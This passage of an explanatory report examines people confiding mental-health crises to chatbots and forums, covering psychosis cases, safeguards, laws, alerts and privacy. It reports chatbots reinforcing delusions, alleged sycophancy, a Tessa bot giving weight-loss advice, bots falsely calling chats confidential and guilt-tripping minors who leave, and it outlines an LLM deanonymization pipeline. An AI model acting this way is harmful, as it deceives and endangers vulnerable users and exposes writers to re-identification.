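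She recovered after hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had stopped the medication and resumed using chatbots intensively, the psychosis returned. The relapse could suggest that the chatbot played a part, but she had also resumed a prescription stimulant, which can contribute to psychosis. She had also been short of sleep before the first episode. The report establishes that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without it.

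In a 2026 study, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the hospital records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is about 0.07 per cent, but the true share could be higher because many clinicians would not have asked about chatbots. The records also can't show whether chatbot use worsened the delusions or the delusions led patients to use chatbots more.

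News reports are a poorer guide to how often these cases occur. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 cases, or about two per case. Readers who see several articles about the same person can easily overestimate the number of cases.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people were conspiring to kill him and that he was "a warrior with divine purpose", according to Courthouse News. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt the estate's suit in favour of a separate state case over Adams's death. The judge had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, Daily Journal (2026) reports. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

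OpenAI responded to the mental-health suits in general by urging people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)). The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their request to group the California cases that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". Reports like Pierre's make this a reasonable hypothesis but don't prove it.

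### The helpline and the chatbot

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline, staffed by employees and volunteers, for people with eating disorders and their families. In March 2023, soon after the employees voted to unionize, NEDA told them the helpline would close. Workers accused NEDA of retaliating against the union. NEDA cited legal risk and the growing number of people contacting the helpline in crisis.

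NEDA planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot that taught people about body image. In a randomized trial by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used Tessa or joined a waiting list, and Tessa's users became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape. But Tessa followed a script written by experts, and its designers never intended it to replace the helpline.

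In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, which could trigger a relapse in someone with the illness. NEDA first disputed her account, then withdrew Tessa after seeing screenshots. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, said it had added generative AI to Tessa's question-and-answer feature as part of an upgrade that its contract covered. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

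NEDA closed its helpline as planned, which left it with neither the human service nor the chatbot. Tessa's trial was sound evidence about the scripted version but not the upgraded one.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Changing or removing a chatbot can also distress the people who rely on it. In February 2023, Replika's maker stopped its companions from having erotic conversations. Many users described the change as a partner suddenly becoming a different person, and moderators of a Replika subreddit posted suicide-prevention resources. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. When the companion app Soulmate shut down that September, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person.

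OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In many of the lawsuits, plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o was defective because it was sycophantic, a trait close to the warmth that some users missed.

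These reports show that the distress can be real, but not how common or lasting it is, since people who felt little had less reason to post or answer a survey. They also suggest that companies should withdraw companions gradually, even when they have a good safety reason. Character.AI did this in late 2025, when it set a daily time limit for under-18s before barring them from open-ended chats.

### Crisis referral

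The most common safeguard is referral to a crisis line, though getting users to call is much harder than giving them the number. When the system detects a risk of suicide, the chatbot is meant to respond supportively and give the user a local line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom.

Some of the best evidence on this came from Koko years before its experiment with GPT-3. Adam Jaroszewski, Rob Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) studied Koko users whose posts suggested a crisis. Only 22 per cent said they were very likely to use the services Koko suggested. The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that addressed common reasons for not seeking help. A few hours later, these users were 23 per cent more likely than the others to report contacting a crisis service. Only 41 per cent answered the follow-up, so the effect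 is uncertain, but a referral seems to work better when it addresses the person's objections.

Receiving only a hotline number can also feel like a rejection. In another Fortune article (2025), the physician Ateev Mehrotra, who has studied chatbots' answers about suicide, complained that most chatbots just tell people to call a hotline and put the problem "right back on the person". A mental-health professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said that someone who receives only a number might feel "the AI is hanging up on them". One user in the study avoided 988 because it had once checked their location.

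Still, the professionals generally supported referral, because they considered an LLM too unpredictable to handle a crisis alone. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) recommends a middle course in which the chatbot acts as a bridge to human support, for example by helping the user prepare to talk to someone. This would suit many of the people it surveyed about using AI in a crisis, since 32 per cent of them had no professional or peer available at the time.

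### Age limits and parental controls

Age limits are meant to keep minors away from chatbots that could harm them, or give them a more restricted version. Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chats. Dovhaniuk notes in *ChatGPT will notify loved ones about the userʼs suicidal thoughts* that OpenAI restricts what ChatGPT tells users it judges to be minors. Software that estimates age from behaviour will miss some teenagers and restrict some adults, who may then have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

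A teenager who loses access to one app may turn to a friend, to an app with weaker safeguards or to nobody. To judge the effect of an age limit, researchers would need to follow young people after they lose access, because a fall in the number of minors on one platform doesn't show where they went.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. In February 2026 the company reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures on how many families used the controls or what happened after an alert.

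Experience with social media suggests that few families will use parental controls. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. The controls may also miss the teenagers who most need them, since parents who set them up are probably already paying attention. Teenagers can also avoid the controls by using another chatbot.

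### Reminders that it is an AI

Several laws require companion apps to tell users at intervals that they are not talking to a human. These reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions and weaken attachment. But Sahandi and Banks's survey suggests that some attached users already know the app isn't human.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could even do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and someone who feels isolated may find it painful to be told, while confiding, that only a machine is listening. They infer this from related research rather than from measurements of the reminders' effects.

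Reminders might still help the minority who believe that a chatbot is conscious or has a special message for them. A trial could randomly vary how often users of companion chatbots see a reminder, then measure their attachment, distress and time with other people weeks later. The three-hour interval between reminders in some laws is of limited use because many people never talk to a chatbot for that long without a break.

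### What the laws require

| Law | In force from | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, on AI therapy | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI for support tasks but not to conduct it | State regulator, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, on AI companions | November 2025 | A procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and notices that the companion isn't human at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
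| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | A published suicide-prevention procedure, notice that the chatbot is an AI if users could be misled, and, for known minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Similar notices, hourly for minors, and a ban on manipulating minors into staying | Attorney general and private suits |

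The Illinois law exempts peer support, so community members can keep helping each other without a licence. It also leaves a large gap, because people can still confide in a general-purpose assistant that isn't advertised as a therapist. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the law passed. If some of them switched to ordinary chatbots, the law may have led them to replace a product that specialists had designed for therapy with one that wasn't designed for it.

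Washington passed its law in 2026. The ban on manipulation covers chatbot replies that use guilt or simulated distress when a minor tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues recorded similar replies when simulated users said goodbye. Oregon also passed a companion-chatbot law the same year. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious.

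China issued rules on humanlike AI services in April 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide, and to notify a guardian or emergency contact. That is much more demanding than a referral, because companies would need trained staff at all hours.

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these laws reduce harm. From July 2027, California will require companies to file annual reports that include the number of crisis referrals they make. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in crisis or that the software has become better at noticing them. Because the laws took effect on different dates, researchers may learn more by comparing changes in self-harm between states before and after each law began.

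International standards are at an earlier stage. In March 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being*, an update on a workshop of more than 30 experts, not formal guidance. The experts recommended that governments treat generative AI use as a public mental-health concern, and that companies and regulators assess its effects on mental health, including long-term ones such as emotional dependence. They also recommended that developers design mental-health tools with experts and people with lived experience. The state laws already require companies to have a crisis referral procedure, but experts have not yet agreed on how referral should work, and Caroline Figueroa of Delft University of Technology stressed that agreement is urgently needed.

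### Alerts and the disclosures they depend on

A referral leaves the decision to the user, but an alert brings in somebody else. In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adults a feature that works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026):

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
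3. Trained staff review the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no part of the chat.

Users can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI says in a help page that nobody will review the conversation or alert the contact unless the user has seen the notice in step 2. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it also means a stranger at the company may read the disclosure.

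In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might report threats against others. The following month, it said that if a user under 18 seemed suicidal, it would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm seemed imminent.

Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, predicts that "far fewer suicidal people will confide" in ChatGPT if it starts notifying others. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), she discusses Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT of her suicidal thoughts while hiding how serious they were from everyone around her. After Sophie's death, her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote that AI had catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst, though she reported that it had also advised Sophie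 to seek professional help and confide in loved ones. Freedenthal, who hid her own suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, considers it unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy.

Research on therapy supports her concern. Freedenthal cites a study in which 48 per cent of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or doctor. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed such thoughts, and about 70 per cent said they feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. People may react differently to an alert that goes to a friend they have chosen.

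*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental-health problems and found that they most often turned to AI because they feared that telling a person would burden them, lead to judgment or set off consequences they couldn't control. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should hand them over to a human at once.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Let *c* be the average benefit of confiding in a chatbot, *a* the average extra benefit of having alerts among those who still confide, and *d* the share of people whom alerts deter. If those people get no help elsewhere, alerts do more good than harm when:

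(1 − d) × (c + a) > c, or a > c × d / (1 − d)

If alerts deter 20 per cent of people, they must add at least a quarter as much benefit as confiding does. If they deter half, they must add at least as much. But *c* may be negative for some people. In the same survey, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying more on chatbots and having more experiences of chatbots facilitating harm. Someone whom a chatbot is making worse could benefit from being deterred from using it.

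Making alerts optional should reduce *d*, because anyone who objects can leave them off. But the people most determined to keep a secret are the least likely to name a contact. The man behind the library would probably not name his wife. He might name his brother-in-law, if he could do it before he became desperate and if he trusted him not to tell her.

No published trial has yet measured *a* or *d* for chatbots. Researchers could measure deterrence without waiting for a crisis by randomly varying what new users learn about alerts, then comparing how openly users discuss their troubles and how many quit. Researchers would also have to ask contacts what they did after an alert and users whether it helped, since a frightened or angry relative could make things worse.

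## Privacy and re-identification of what people disclose

An alert to a friend is one way a disclosure can reach someone the writer didn't have in mind. Companies also share and sell data, courts demand it, badly configured servers expose it, and strangers can sometimes work out who wrote a post.

People use "anonymous" to mean that other members don't know who the writer is, that the platform doesn't know either, or that nobody could find out, however hard they tried. A throwaway account normally provides only anonymity from other members. Reddit still receives the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and nobody can guarantee that the user will never be re-identified, because that depends on what they wrote and what else is public.

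| | What other people see | What the platform can see | What could identify him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway account | One post and a new username | His IP address, his device and any email address he gave | Details that someone who knows him would recognise |
| Long-lived pseudonym | Years of posts | The same, over years | Many small clues in combination |
| Paid chatbot account | Nothing, unless he shares a chat | His email address, payment record and every message | The account itself |

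### What a chatbot company holds

Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments expected an AI to be more confidential than a human stranger. No other person takes part in a chatbot conversation, but the user often has an account in their own name, pays with a bank card and leaves a history on the company's servers, which some chatbots draw on in later conversations. The man behind the library could easily be anonymous to the people who read his Reddit post but identifiable to the company that runs his chatbot.

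A platform's records can include more than the user's own words. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Character.AI ties each chat to a profile and an IP address, and that it gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Software that looks for signs of suicide risk may protect users, but it also produces a list of people who seem suicidal.

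Chatbots can mislead users about the privacy of what they disclose. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office. When users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space", although the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal data in a sale. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Real therapists talk like this, so a model that imitates one will too, but the model can't control what the company does with the chat.

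### Re-identification with language models

Researchers have known for years that a few facts can identify a person. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film website. But such methods needed structured data, and identifying someone from ordinary posts took a skilled investigator hours. Most pseudonymous writers were safe because nobody would spend that long trying to identify them.

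Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that LLMs can do much of this work cheaply. In some tests they gave an AI agent a description of an online profile and let it search the web, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In others they divided the task into stages:

1. An LLM extracts clues from a person's posts, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
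2. Software searches a large pool of other profiles for the ones that resemble these clues most closely.
3. An LLM compares the best candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is in each match, and the researchers discard those below a threshold.

A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable matches. The table lists recall (here, the share of people identified correctly) and precision (the share of guesses that were right).

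| Test | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search: users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Web search: academics on Reddit | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Web search: Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Web search: scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Matching LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 54% | 90% |
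| Matching Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |
| Matching Reddit users' older and newer comments | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |

On the LinkedIn task, a method adapted from the Netflix study had a recall of only 0.1 per cent at the same precision.

These recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. To check the answers, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they already knew, such as Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. They removed names and links from the profiles, but people who openly identify themselves may also share more of other details. In the last two tests, they split each person's Reddit activity in two and tried to match the halves, which are likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

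The interviews with scientists are closer to a real case because Anthropic had redacted them before publication. The agent found nine people, though Lermen and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether the matches were correct. The scientists had also talked about their past research, and published papers are much easier to look up than private information such as a secret about a marriage.

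In most of the tests, everyone also had a match waiting in the pool. A real attacker wouldn't know whether the writer of a post had another account there at all, which affects precision:

precision = m × t / (m × t + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Of those people, the system identifies a share t correctly and matches a share w to the wrong person. Of the people with no match, it still names somebody for a share f.

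Suppose an attacker tries to identify 10,000 throwaway accounts, and only 100 of them have a match. Of those 100, the system links 50 per cent to the right person (t) and 2 per cent to the wrong person (w). It also wrongly links 1 per cent of the other 9,900 accounts to someone (f). The system would then make 50 correct identifications and 101 wrong ones, a precision of 33 per cent. About two in three of the people it named would not have written the post linked to them, but an employer or relative might still believe that they had written about suicide.

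Lermen and colleagues estimate that a strict enough threshold avoids this problem, and that the system could still identify 9 per cent of matchable people at 90 per cent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require f to be about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate, so their estimate is very uncertain.

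### One post or ten years of posts

None of these tests involved a throwaway account with a single post. The test that matched older and newer comments used only people with at least 200 comments over at least three years. The film test best indicates how much a small amount of information reveals. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3.1 per cent for people whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1 per cent for those with ten or more.

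A throwaway post of four sentences therefore gives a stranger little to search with, because many married men lose their jobs in March. But the man's neighbour only has to consider the few dozen people he knows. In the LinkedIn test, reducing the pool from 89,000 candidates to ten raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 55 per cent to 90 per cent. Those profiles contained far more text than one post, but a smaller pool makes identification easier here too. A throwaway account protects the man better from strangers than from his family and neighbours, whom he most wants to hide from.

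The protection weakens if he keeps using the account. Other members may ask his age, his trade or where he lives so that they can give better advice, and each answer reduces the number of people he could be.

Over ten years on his football account, he may have mentioned his town, his old employer and his children's ages, none of which seemed private at the time. Together, these details could lead someone to his LinkedIn profile. If he had also written about suicide from that account, anyone who identified him for another reason would find that post too.

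Experienced peer supporters may be at greater risk of re-identification than the people they help. They often repeat their own story under the same name because doing so earns members' trust. De Choudhury and De found that throwaway users were much more likely to have written posts than comments, so many supporters probably reply from accounts with a long history. If re-identification becomes common, some may share less or stop replying.

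Deleting old posts helps only partly, because it doesn't remove copies that others have already made. Lermen and colleagues, for example, took Reddit comments from archives that anyone can download.

### Disclosures that organisations passed on

Others can obtain what people disclosed without re-identifying anyone if the organisation they confided in shares the data. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer people in distress by text message. In January 2022 Politico reported that it had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it partly owned. Loris used them to develop AI that helps customer-service agents understand how customers feel, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. EPIC, an American privacy group, argued that commercial use of such messages crosses an ethical line no matter how thoroughly the charity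 removes identifying details.

Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. The charity added in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the conversations.

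Crisis Text Line still defends its motives. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes that the charity never made money from identifiable information and in the end gained nothing financially from Loris. She points out that texters receive a link to the privacy policy at the start of every conversation, must consent to it, and can have their data deleted by texting DELETE.

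There is no public evidence that anyone identified a texter from the shared data. The stronger objection concerns consent, because someone thinking about suicide is in no position to study a privacy policy before asking for help. Anonymisation is also a weaker defence than it seemed in 2022, because an AI agent has since identified scientists from redacted interviews.

According to Fortune (2023), the online counselling company BetterHelp asked customers about suicidal thoughts and medication before matching them with a counsellor, and promised to keep their health information private except for limited purposes such as counselling. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that BetterHelp then gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

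An advertising company that recognises an email address on a list from BetterHelp learns that one of its users has looked for counselling, even without reading a therapy session. BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $7.8 million for partial refunds. The settlement order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and limits how long it can keep personal data. BetterHelp must also tell the companies that received the data to delete it, though customers can't easily check whether they all did.

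### Conversations exposed by accident

In the summer of 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health. Users had created a link to share each chat and ticked a box that made it discoverable, but many probably didn't realise what that meant. OpenAI removed the option. Forbes then reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users pressed its share button. Most of these chats had no name attached, but some people had typed identifying details into them.

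That October, the news site Cybernews reported that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left about 43 million messages from more than 400,000 users on an unprotected server. The data contained IP addresses and device identifiers, which could help someone link users to data from other leaks.

Services staffed by people have suffered worse breaches. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of roughly 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients and published therapists' notes. The risk comes from keeping detailed records of what people confide, whether to a person or a chatbot. But chatbot companies often keep complete transcripts, while a therapist may write only a short summary.

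### The sale of Character.AI

When a company fails, its users' conversations may be among its most valuable assets. After Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, the plan was to sell the platform along with the chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that played therapists or doctors.

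Smalley reports 12 million monthly active users worldwide. If each active user has one account, at least 9 million of the US accounts were therefore idle in a typical month. Many of their owners may have stopped using the app long ago and never heard about the sale.

The bankruptcy court can restrict what a company sells. If a company has told customers that it won't transfer their personal data, US bankruptcy law generally requires either that the sale follow that policy or that the court consider the sale with advice from a privacy ombudsman. Character.AI's policy was ambiguous. It said the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration", but it also allowed a transfer if someone bought the company. Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. In November, the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*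 (2026) that the court had appointed an independent monitor to review the proposed sale of chats.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's planned sale of user chats, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). They complained that users would have no chance to delete their data before the transfer and that the buyer could resell it, according to *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, 2026). The likely buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. The company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the buyer.

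The contract supports some of the states' concerns. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the buyer required a court order letting the chats move without fresh consent. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no commitments in the contract about privacy afterwards. Before the company filed this contract, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to changes. The two sides may still disagree about how far it binds a new owner.

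Character.AI responded to some of the criticism in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which announced the result of the auction. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI said this was not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner would run the app and users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that no under-18s' accounts or associated data would move to the buyer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

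Moving the chats could spare current users distress. Some people grieved when Replika changed its companions or Soulmate shut down, and deleting every chat history at Character.AI could have a similar effect. But the company could ask active users whether they want to move, and then delete the data of those who don't reply. The exception for under-18s also depends on identifying them. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the company's age checks missed it, their chats would probably move with the rest.

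### Whether the law keeps a chat secret

In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jaffee v. Redmond* that federal courts can't force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal confidential conversations with a patient. This protection, called privilege, has exceptions. US law has no established equivalent for conversations with a chatbot, even one that plays a therapist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that a court could require the company to hand over users' most sensitive chats in a lawsuit. He thought people should have the same privacy with an AI as with a therapist.

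Chats can become evidence in disputes that have nothing to do with the user. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including many that users had deleted. The general duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. In a criminal case in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The same reasoning would make it hard to claim psychotherapist-patient privilege for conversations with a chatbot.

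Conversations with peers aren't usually legally privileged either. Members of an Alcoholics Anonymous group in New York testified against Paul Cox, who had told them he believed he had killed two people. A federal appeals court reinstated his manslaughter conviction in 2002. A chatbot company, however, can produce a complete, timestamped transcript, while a peer supporter may remember only part of what someone said.

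Privacy laws govern how a company handles data, but they don't generally stop a court from demanding it. The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most health-care providers, insurers and companies that work for them. It usually doesn't apply to a forum or a general-purpose chatbot, so a sentence about suicide may have much less legal protection in a chat than in a clinic's records. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp. European data-protection law gives health information extra protection, whether or not a clinic holds it.

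### Age checks and anonymous access

Laws that protect children can make it harder for anyone to seek help anonymously. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The law doesn't ban support for people with these problems, but a platform may find it easier to restrict a whole community than to separate posts that encourage self-harm from posts by people trying to stop. British Reddit users reported having to prove their age to read communities about sexual assault and giving up smoking.

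Reddit users in Britain can prove their age by sending a selfie or a photo of an identity document to a contractor called Persona. Reddit says it receives the result and a date of birth but not the photo. The man behind the library would remain anonymous to other members, but he might not believe that, and being asked for his passport just before he confesses could stop him.

He would have some reason to be cautious. In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support. Some of these users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

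Some age-check systems reveal less because a separate service checks someone's age once and issues a digital token that proves only that they are over 18. If the system is designed properly, the forum doesn't learn who the person is and the checking service doesn't learn which forum they visited. The European Commission has been testing an app like this since 2025. Such a system would still exclude adults without suitable documents, and it wouldn't help a 15-year-old who wants to ask strangers about self-harm because they can't ask their parents.

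### Protections and what they cost

| Protection | What it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new account for each sensitive post | Readers who know the regular account | No lasting relationships or reputation, and some communities hold back posts from new accounts |
| Leaving out or changing details | Recognition by acquaintances, and re-identification | Less specific advice |
| Temporary chats and deletion | Later leaks, sales and court orders | The chatbot can't refer back to them, and the company may keep copies for a time |
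| An AI model on the user's own device | Access by a chatbot company | A capable computer, usually a weaker model, and nobody to notice a crisis |
| Short retention periods | Leaks, sales and court orders | Less evidence if a user or family later alleges harm |
| Limits on bulk downloads | Large-scale re-identification | Harder for independent researchers to study the platform |
| Consent before a sale | Transfer to an unknown owner | A lower price for creditors, and lost histories for users who miss the message |

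Leaving out details can make replies less informative. In Lee and colleagues' study, people seeking information got a larger share of informative replies when they disclosed more. The man could reasonably leave out the library and the month, which don't affect the advice he needs, but the advice would be less useful if he left out that his wife doesn't know.

Platforms can slow down automated copying, and AI companies can look for users who are trying to identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could reliably block these attempts, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise a profile or compare two texts. A person could ask an LLM to remove identifying clues from a post before publishing it. The LLM may catch details they have overlooked, but some clues usually remain. Unless the model runs on their own device, they also have to send the original post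 to another company.
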